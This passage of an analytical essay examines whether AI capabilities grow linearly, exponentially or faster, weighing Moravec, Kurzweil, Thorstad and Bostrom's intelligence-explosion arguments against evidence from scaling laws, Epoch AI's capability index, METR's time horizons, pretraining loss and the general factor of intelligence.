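The same threshold applies to separate generations of chips. Suppose the first generation takes two years to develop, and the nth is n² times as fast as the first. If development time falls in proportion, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite. Growth is still rapid, with speed doubling about every 17 months, and the millionth generation, a million times as fast as the first, arrives after 29 years.

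Moravec's equations assume that research speeds up in proportion to total computing power. In a 1999 mailing-list discussion, *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney objected that this proportion would not last, because returns diminish and a growing number of computers and people lose effort to coordination. Another participant complained that such exercises reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Unlike Finney, Solomonoff had argued in an afterthought to his essay that a machine n times as large would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts can share everything they know, while human scientists have to put their ideas into words. Neither Finney nor Solomonoff offered measurements.

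### Kurzweil's steeper curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that computing had been growing faster than exponentially long before AI could contribute. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous twentieth-century calculators and computers on a graph where exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the points curved upward. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

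The machines span five technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected engineers to reach the limit of shrinking transistors by 2019, but he thought a sixth technology would then take over, as earlier ones had.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, fits a formula to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

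The right-hand side is −5 in 1900, 9.4 in 2000 and 16 in 2023. Apart from a constant, the logarithm itself grows exponentially, so the growth is doubly exponential.

The appendix attributes the pattern partly to growing spending on computing. In its model, computer speed is proportional to accumulated knowledge about computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed multiplied by the resources spent on computing. With constant resources, speed grows exponentially. Growth becomes doubly exponential only if resources also grow exponentially, as the appendix assumes. But spending on computing can't grow faster than the economy forever, and when its growth slows, this reason for a shrinking doubling time weakens.

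In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus found that efficiency improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the Second World War, and that computer power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Kurzweil's formula, by contrast, has speed per dollar rising about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone. A later version of the study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, also reports a major break around the war.

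One sudden acceleration followed by steady exponential growth would also bend upward on Kurzweil's graph. Nordhaus's average can't show which description fits the years after 1940, because Kurzweil's formula averages 51% a year over the same period. But the two descriptions lead to very different forecasts. From 2001 to 2023, steady growth of 55% a year multiplies computer power by about 15,000, while Kurzweil's formula multiplies it by 2.4 million. From 2001 to 2049, the formula's multiple is more than 20 million times that of steady growth.

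Kurzweil has some statistical support. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject plain exponential growth in all six. The published version, *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues), questions whether such trends are sustainable. Rejecting a constant growth rate also doesn't establish what pattern growth follows instead. A single break in the trend would be enough to reject a constant rate, as would a rate that rises for a century and then falls.

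### Research effort, factories and heat

The four-year series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. According to Thorstad, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Chips went through about 21.5 doublings in that time, so each doubling needed roughly 14% more effort than the one before.

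This weakens the argument only slightly. Each doubling takes 1.14 times as much work as the last, but if AI does all the research and its speed doubles each time the chips double, it does that work at twice the speed. The doublings then last 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, and the series ends after 4.7 years instead of 4.

The result depends on treating research effort as pure thinking. Bloom and colleagues' figure covers capital as well as labour, and faster thinking doesn't build laboratories or factories. Thorstad lists other physical steps that take time, such as mining materials, making equipment, and generating and distributing energy.

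Suppose that 18 months of the original two-year doubling time go to thinking and six months to building and testing, and that only the thinking speeds up. Each doubling would still take at least six months, so computer speed would not become infinite in a finite time. Growth would approach an exponential rate about four times as fast as before. After eight years, computers would be about 1,000 times as fast, compared with 16 times if every doubling took two years.

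Physics may stop the doublings. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms wide, and quantum effects make smaller ones harder to control. Packing in more transistors also requires more energy, which heats the chip. Most forecasters he cites think Moore's law will end this decade or has already ended.

Around 2000, chipmakers stopped raising processor frequencies because the chips would have overheated. Since then, they have made chips faster mostly by putting several processors on each one. This helps to run more AI researchers at once, but it doesn't necessarily make each researcher think faster.

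Even without these obstacles, the series would show growth in computer speed, which is a physical quantity with a true zero. Measuring that growth still requires choosing what to count. Nordhaus put the total improvement since manual computing at between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard of performance. There is no agreed standard for intelligence. Thorstad points out that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He argues that anyone who believes this should explain what kind of intelligence they mean and why it would give machines the powers that forecasters predict.

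### What more computing buys

Language models offer a way to measure what additional computing power achieves. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of a text, and its prediction error is larger the less probability it gave to what actually came next. Part of this error is irreducible, because even a perfect predictor can't know what a writer will choose to say. The rest falls roughly as a power of the computing power C used in training:

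error = irreducible error + k · C^(−α)

The constant k sets the size of the reducible part, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks. Researchers call this kind of relationship a scaling law. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times (2^20) as much computing power.

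The table shows the same improvement in three ways.

| Computing power | Reducible error | Number of 11% cuts | 1 / reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 6 | 2.00 |

If computing power grows tenfold in each period, the error falls by a smaller amount each time, the number of cuts rises linearly, and the reciprocal of the error rises exponentially, by 12% a period. All three columns show heavy diminishing returns to computing power, but progress over time appears to be slowing down when measured by the error, steady when measured by the number of cuts, and speeding up when measured by the reciprocal.

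Prediction error is also an uncertain guide to ability. Grammar and topic make most words easy to predict. If one word in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument, a model that learns to follow it will barely reduce its average error. A small drop in average error could therefore reflect a large gain in reasoning or none. A scaling law describes only one way of training models, and developers can improve on its curve by finding better methods, as the faster fall in OpenAI's prediction error in 2026 suggests.

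Older evidence comes from particular tasks. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance.

In chess, a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility has to consider about 30 times as many positions to look one move further ahead. Good programs skip most of the bad moves, but each additional move still multiplies the work. Weather forecasters face a similar problem, because small errors in today's measurements grow exponentially over the forecast. If errors double every two days, forecasters have to halve the initial error to forecast two days further ahead.

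Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, and invites critics to name measures of performance that have grown exponentially. The odds of beating a fixed opponent at chess are one such measure, since they grow exponentially when Elo ratings grow linearly. His survey evidence shows that more computing power had diminishing returns on the scales researchers normally use, but it can't show that intelligence has grown linearly, because that depends on whether Elo points or odds measure intelligence better.

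### Putting the curves together

Many people summarise the evidence by saying that intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, so every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of intelligence, whether from 1 to 10 or from a million to ten million. If so, the growth of intelligence over time depends on how computing power grows.

| Growth of computing power | Growth of its logarithm |
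|---|---|
| Linear | Logarithmic |
| Exponential | Linear |
| Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| Singular | Singular |

Moore's law would therefore produce linear gains in intelligence, while Kurzweil's curve would produce exponential ones. If each tenfold increase in computing power per dollar counts as one point, Kurzweil's formula gives 14.4 points for the twentieth century and 49 for the twenty-first. Constant growth of 55% a year gives 19 points every century.

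Gains on this scale can shrink even when a company adds more computing power each year. If its computing power grows sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in the next, it adds more computing power in the second year but gains only 0.40 points, down from 0.78. Moore's law, with a 1.4-fold increase each year, adds 0.15 points a year.

Logarithmic returns also change the feedback argument. Suppose each doubling of chip speed adds one point to the AI researchers' ability, and they work at a rate proportional to their points. If they start at 10 points and the first doubling takes two years, the second takes 1.82 years and the third 1.67. This is Moravec's case in which the nth generation is only n times as fast, so chip speed would not become infinite in a finite time. The researchers' points would grow exponentially, and chip speed would grow doubly exponentially.

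If each doubling also needs about 14% more effort than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found, the second doubling takes 2.08 years, the third 2.18 and the eleventh 3.8. The extra 14% only stretched the earlier series from 4 years to 4.7, but here it makes the doublings slow down instead of speed up. Starting from fewer points would let the doublings get shorter for a while, but they would eventually lengthen, because each added point raises the researchers' ability by a smaller percentage while the effort keeps rising by 14%.

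The right calculation depends on how the AI researchers use the better chips. They could run the same minds faster, run more copies, or train a larger model. Logarithmic returns describe training a larger model, while the four-year series relies on running the same minds faster. A mind that thinks twice as fast can do twice as much thinking in a year without becoming any more intelligent. Thorstad's evidence about hardware is therefore a strong objection to forecasts of exponentially rising intelligence, but a weaker one to forecasts of very fast research.

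### Bostrom's 18 months

Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion assumes that constant effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, a rate he described as roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. Recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of intelligence, would then be falling.

Thorstad replies that both parts of the assumption are wrong. Effort rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and computers' intelligence did not double whenever their hardware did. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising strongly, and that on Bostrom's own model this would not produce even exponential growth.

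The rise in research effort supports Thorstad only if he is also right that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity increased about three-million-fold. If intelligence were proportional to capacity, researchers in 2014 would have been adding three million times as many units of intelligence a year with 18 times the effort. The effort per unit would have fallen by a factor of about 165,000, which is close to what Bostrom assumed. If intelligence is instead the logarithm of capacity, each doubling of capacity adds the same amount, and the effort per unit rose 18-fold.

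He is probably right for most everyday meanings of intelligence. Few people would say the computers of 2014 were three million times as intelligent as those of 1971. But the choice between the two scales still depends on what we think "intelligence" should mean.

Some of the evidence does not depend on that judgement. Chip designers have used computers in their work for decades, so faster chips were already feeding back into chip research. Their computers became millions of times more powerful, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, and each doubling took more research. Better hardware did not start an explosion when human researchers used it as a tool. This is weaker evidence about computers that replace the researchers, because while people do the research, their thinking speed limits it, however fast their tools become.

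### Comparisons with brains

Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what each region of a human brain does takes about 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating the details of every connection takes about 10^19. On his curve, $1,000 buys the lower figure around 2023 and the higher one around 2031, so a thousandfold uncertainty moves the date by only eight years. At 55% growth a year, a thousandfold increase would take 16 years. In both cases, the dates are for when people could afford the hardware, not when they would know how to program it.

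Comparing species is another way to study what a larger brain adds. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, only about half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. If size explained the difference between the two species, modest increases in computing power could have enormous effects. But human brains also differ in their wiring and development, and people learn from a culture that chimpanzees don't have. Elephants have larger brains than people, so size alone can't determine intelligence.

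Brain size explains differences among people even less well. If intelligence rose with the logarithm of brain size, someone whose brain was 10% larger than average would be ahead of the average person by about a twelfth of the gap between chimpanzees and people. Healthy adults' brains vary in size by less than a factor of two, and size predicts test scores only weakly. Yet some people do original mathematics while others struggle with fractions. Interest, education and small differences in how well neurons work or connect may matter more than the number of neurons.

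The gaps among people may also look large because of how we measure them. IQ scores are based on rank, so a population whose abilities were nearly identical would get the same range of scores. AI developers can train one design at several sizes and change nothing else, but when brain size changed during evolution, other things changed too. A curve of intelligence against brain size therefore mixes the effects of size with the effects of those other changes, and its vertical axis usually comes from someone's ranking of animals by how clever they seem.

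## Have successive AI models improved linearly or exponentially?

Researchers can test AI models far more systematically than animals, because they can give two models the same questions and repeat the test as often as they like. Yet the two best-known measures of progress show very different growth. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best models have risen roughly linearly. On the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, they have risen exponentially or faster.

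### How the index and the horizon work

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as competition mathematics or repairs to faulty software. Each one covers only a short stretch of progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It relies on item response theory, as modern mental tests do, but treats a whole benchmark as a single question:

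score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the logistic curve, the usual link function in mental testing. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, so the scale depends on the overlap between the sets of benchmarks used to test different models.

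The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. An early version gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7, and the current version gives it 150. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the current version. In autumn 2026, Jaeho Lee reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took about 14 months, and the 16-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took about 13.

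METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to compare models that are too far apart for any one benchmark. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt them. For most tasks, the difficulty t is the average time (strictly, the geometric mean) that successful people took. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

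P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and an α of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Its chance of success is 77% on a one-hour task, 65% on a two-hour task, 35% on an eight-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI usually finishes several times faster than a person when it succeeds. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

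By early 2026 the best models were completing nearly every task in METR's collection. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 16 hours in May, and METR warns that its measurements above that level are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

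### The same picture on two axes

If we replace C with log h and D with log t, the first formula becomes the second, except that α belongs to the benchmark in the first and to the AI model in the second. The ability METR estimates is therefore the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI plots ability itself and gets a nearly straight line, while METR plots the horizon, which rises exponentially when its logarithm rises in a straight line.

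A cruder measure, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, gives much the same result. Every model attempts all the tasks, so this share almost determines its estimated ability. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A model that improves from 40% to 70% gains about five doublings, so its horizon becomes about 32 times as long.

The table uses rounded horizons from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last column applies the rule of 6 points per doubling.

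| Model | Time horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings | Implied gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | | | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 | 18 points |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 | 20 points |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 540 | 2.0 | 12 points |

Each step is much larger than the one before when measured in minutes, but the steps are similar in size when measured in doublings or points of score. On those two measures, the last two steps are the smallest, although they also took the least time.

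The axes do not match perfectly. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview looked alarming on METR's graph but was close to the existing trend on the ECI. A model that is unusually good at programming gains more on a scale made of programming tasks than on a broader one.

METR found empirically that better models can do much longer tasks, and it did not create the exponential by definition. It measured the human times separately, and nothing guaranteed that a model's success would fall steadily with the logarithm of those times. But this result shows how ability grows only if an extra hour of human working time always represents the same amount of ability.

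### Are minutes units of ability?

METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, this 426-minute gain would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which comes to 293 minutes. Measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3, compared with 9.2 between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5.

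Part of this may be measurement error. Timothy Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and on the horizon for 80% success the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But better data would not remove the oddity, because in any series that keeps doubling, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it. If capability is proportional to task length in minutes, each recent doubling was as large an advance as all earlier AI progress combined.

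One reason to accept task length as a measure of ability is that employers pay for labour by the hour, and a contractor who can finish a two-day job unsupervised can take on work that a contractor limited to one-day jobs can't. Time also has a true zero. Our sense that Opus 4.6 is only somewhat better than Opus 4.5 may be like our sense of loudness, which rises much more slowly than the physical power of a sound. Equal steps in test scores would then correspond to exponential gains in a real underlying quantity.

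The same reasoning would apply to people, though. Someone who goes from learning multiplication tables to earning a doctorate in mathematics can eventually solve problems that would have taken them years as a child, if they could have solved them at all. We would have to say that their ability had grown by many orders of magnitude, and that AI could become a thousand times better than an average person at mathematics while remaining far below the best mathematicians.

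Human working time may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. In one common model of test-taking, each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, and each extra unit of ability divides it:

time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

If this is right, a steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks AI can handle will appear as exponential growth in the minutes people need for those tasks. METR's own engineers finished some tasks from their codebase about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired, and few would call them ten times as intelligent. So a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular kind of worker. METR says its estimates are closer to the time a new hire would need than to the time someone who knows the project would need.

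A long task may also be hard mainly because it has many steps. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of finishing 6.6 steps. At 95% the figure is 13.5 steps, and at 97.5% it is about 27. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps, so a small gain in accuracy near 100% produces a large gain in the horizon. This explains how the exponential could arise, but leaves open whether halving the error rate from 10% is more or less progress than halving it from 5%.

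METR has also tried measuring progress in money. In July 2026 it defined an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of speedup. After METR checked the models' results, it found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved no speedup, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had achieved about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Because a rise from zero has no growth factor, we can't yet tell from these results whether the growth is exponential.

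Horizons are much shorter on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. This is a rough calculation from two points for each date, but it suggests that the horizon on this work started far below METR's and grew at a similar rate.

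The result depends on the success rate required. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues from OpenAI's data that the horizon for 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam's finding and METR's trend can both be right if models became able to attempt longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

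### Has progress sped up since 2024?

The line can become steeper on any axis we choose. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. WeirdML is a benchmark that gives models five attempts to write working machine learning code without outside tools.

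The researchers compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to data from the earlier models, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This is stricter than measuring how closely each curve fits past data, since a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

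Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, this means growth was still exponential, but at a higher rate. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

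WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because AI companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, or because a year of results from before reasoning models was too little to reveal a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

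The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of improvement. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

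In the middle row, the change raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Estimated horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR attributes the changes in the models' estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise in the test runs, and a small share to new testing software. It considers the new collection better, but believes the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so produce a slightly different trend. The 2019–2025 row barely tests this, because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

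Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people it timed were a small and biased sample. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate more. For instance, if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, it would have underestimated the long horizons most.

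A change in the benchmarks could explain the acceleration of 2024 without any change in the speed of AI progress. METR's collection mainly combines a set of short tasks, which mostly involve a single action, with a set of long tasks, which involve many actions in sequence. If a model's success rate on single actions rises 5 points, from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a sequence of 20 rises 24 points, from 12% to 36%. As models finished the short tasks and moved on to the long ones, their scores would have started rising faster even if the models were improving at a constant rate. The scores did start rising faster at about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out.

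Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. The α in the ECI's formula is supposed to correct for differences in sharpness, but it works properly only if every benchmark follows the same logistic curve. If the newer benchmarks follow a different one, some of the change in the tests will appear as a change in the models.

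This account would also explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration. The account isn't conclusive, because reasoning models and the new benchmarks arrived at about the same time and either could have caused the bend. But it makes the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

A second possible acceleration began in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. Anthropic's released models do not clearly show the speedup. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards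 Potential RSI in 2027* that they could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that this pattern no longer fits once the company's unreleased models are included.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* considers whether time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025 because of a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that could not last. Even if growth then returned to its old speed, two years at that rate would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months, the earlier rate. A short burst and a lasting change of rate lead to very different forecasts for 2030, and two years of data aren't enough to distinguish them.

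### The S-curve that forecast a plateau

Growth that looks exponential may be the start of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

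The S-curve matched the existing data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured this error in minutes and had chosen their curve to minimise it, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the data. In minutes, predicting 190 for a model at 170 gives a squared error 400 times as large as predicting two for a model at one, but in logarithms the second error is much larger. The choice of scale therefore affects which curve appears to fit better, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

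Estimates for later models exceed the ceiling this forecast implies. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's figures at that point were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the ceiling was a little over three hours. Adding half to allow for METR's revised tasks makes it about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and Mythos Preview reached about 16 by May.

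Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the total growing almost exponentially. The model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until July. But even doubling every seven months from the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in their data, gives only about six and a half hours by July. The longer horizons already measured, and METR's report of continued exponential growth in November, count against this forecast too.

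The paper presented a plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction, and its failure is only weak evidence about whether growth will level off later. METR explains that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The failure also doesn't refute Ge and colleagues' more general argument that if each technology eventually stops producing gains, continued exponential growth depends on new ones arriving in time. We can't tell from a graph of past horizons whether they will.

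### Prediction error

A third axis, prediction error, uses neither benchmarks nor human times. It measures the result of pretraining, the stage before developers teach a language model to answer questions or reason. The error, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on text from OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing breakthroughs in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

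OpenAI's graph shows that the loss began to fall much faster in 2026. Under a scaling law, steady growth in computing power would have made the loss fall by less each year. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has helped design its newest models.

The steeper fall is good evidence that pretraining has improved faster, but it doesn't show how much faster intelligence has grown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. If loss measured intelligence, OpenAI's models would have barely become more intelligent over that period, yet their time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Most of that progress came from reasoning and other training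 after pretraining, which the loss doesn't reflect.

The slow years also make the later fall look more dramatic, and some of their slowness may be an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so such a change can raise the loss per piece even if the model is just as good. Mowshowitz reports concern that the graph may not correct for this, and that Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

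Losses reported by different companies are comparable when the companies use the same text and split it into the same pieces. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test, close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol before that model's later training.

Even when loss is measured accurately, there is no agreement on how it relates to intelligence. Some of the loss is irreducible, meaning no model could remove it, but nobody knows how much. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29% of the reducible loss if the irreducible part is 0.4, or 48% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects smaller drops in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the irreducible level. He also expects new abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know which ones.

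## Does one general factor describe both people and AI systems?

A growth curve has one vertical axis, so a growth curve for intelligence has to combine many abilities into a single number. For people, psychologists justify this with the general factor, or g. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Researchers have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in many cultures and in several other species. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.

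### How factor analysis extracts g

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations. With a single hidden quantity, a person's score on each test is

score = loading × g + a part specific to that test

with everything in standard deviations from the group's average. The loading is how strongly the test depends on g. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

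Suppose vocabulary scores correlate at 0.56 with puzzle scores and 0.48 with memory scores, and puzzle scores correlate at 0.42 with memory scores. A single general factor, g, reproduces all three correlations if its loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. Squaring each loading gives the share of that test's variance that g explains, which is 64%, 49% and 36% here, or about half on average. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a typical range of 40–60% for intelligence tests and notes that g also predicts school results, job performance, income and longevity.

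A one-factor model can easily fit three tests, because it has three loadings to match three correlations, but with ten tests it has only ten loadings for 45 correlations, so it can fail. For people, one factor isn't quite enough, because similar tests correlate more than g alone would predict. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which guides the design of most modern IQ tests, therefore has three levels, with g at the top, about 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

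Factor analysis describes differences within a group, not the group's level. If a drug raised everyone's scores by the same amount, the correlations between tests wouldn't change. A strong general factor among AI models therefore wouldn't show that any of them is intelligent. The factor doesn't provide a unit of measurement either. A g score is a weighted sum of test scores, so the spacing of g scores depends on the spacing of the test scores.

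### Why mental tests correlate

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from g as a single capacity that causes the regularity. Spearman believed in such a capacity and called it mental energy. Later psychologists proposed that it was the speed of mental processing or the efficiency of a particular brain network. Under any of these explanations, g would extend to another kind of mind only if that mind depended on the same thing.

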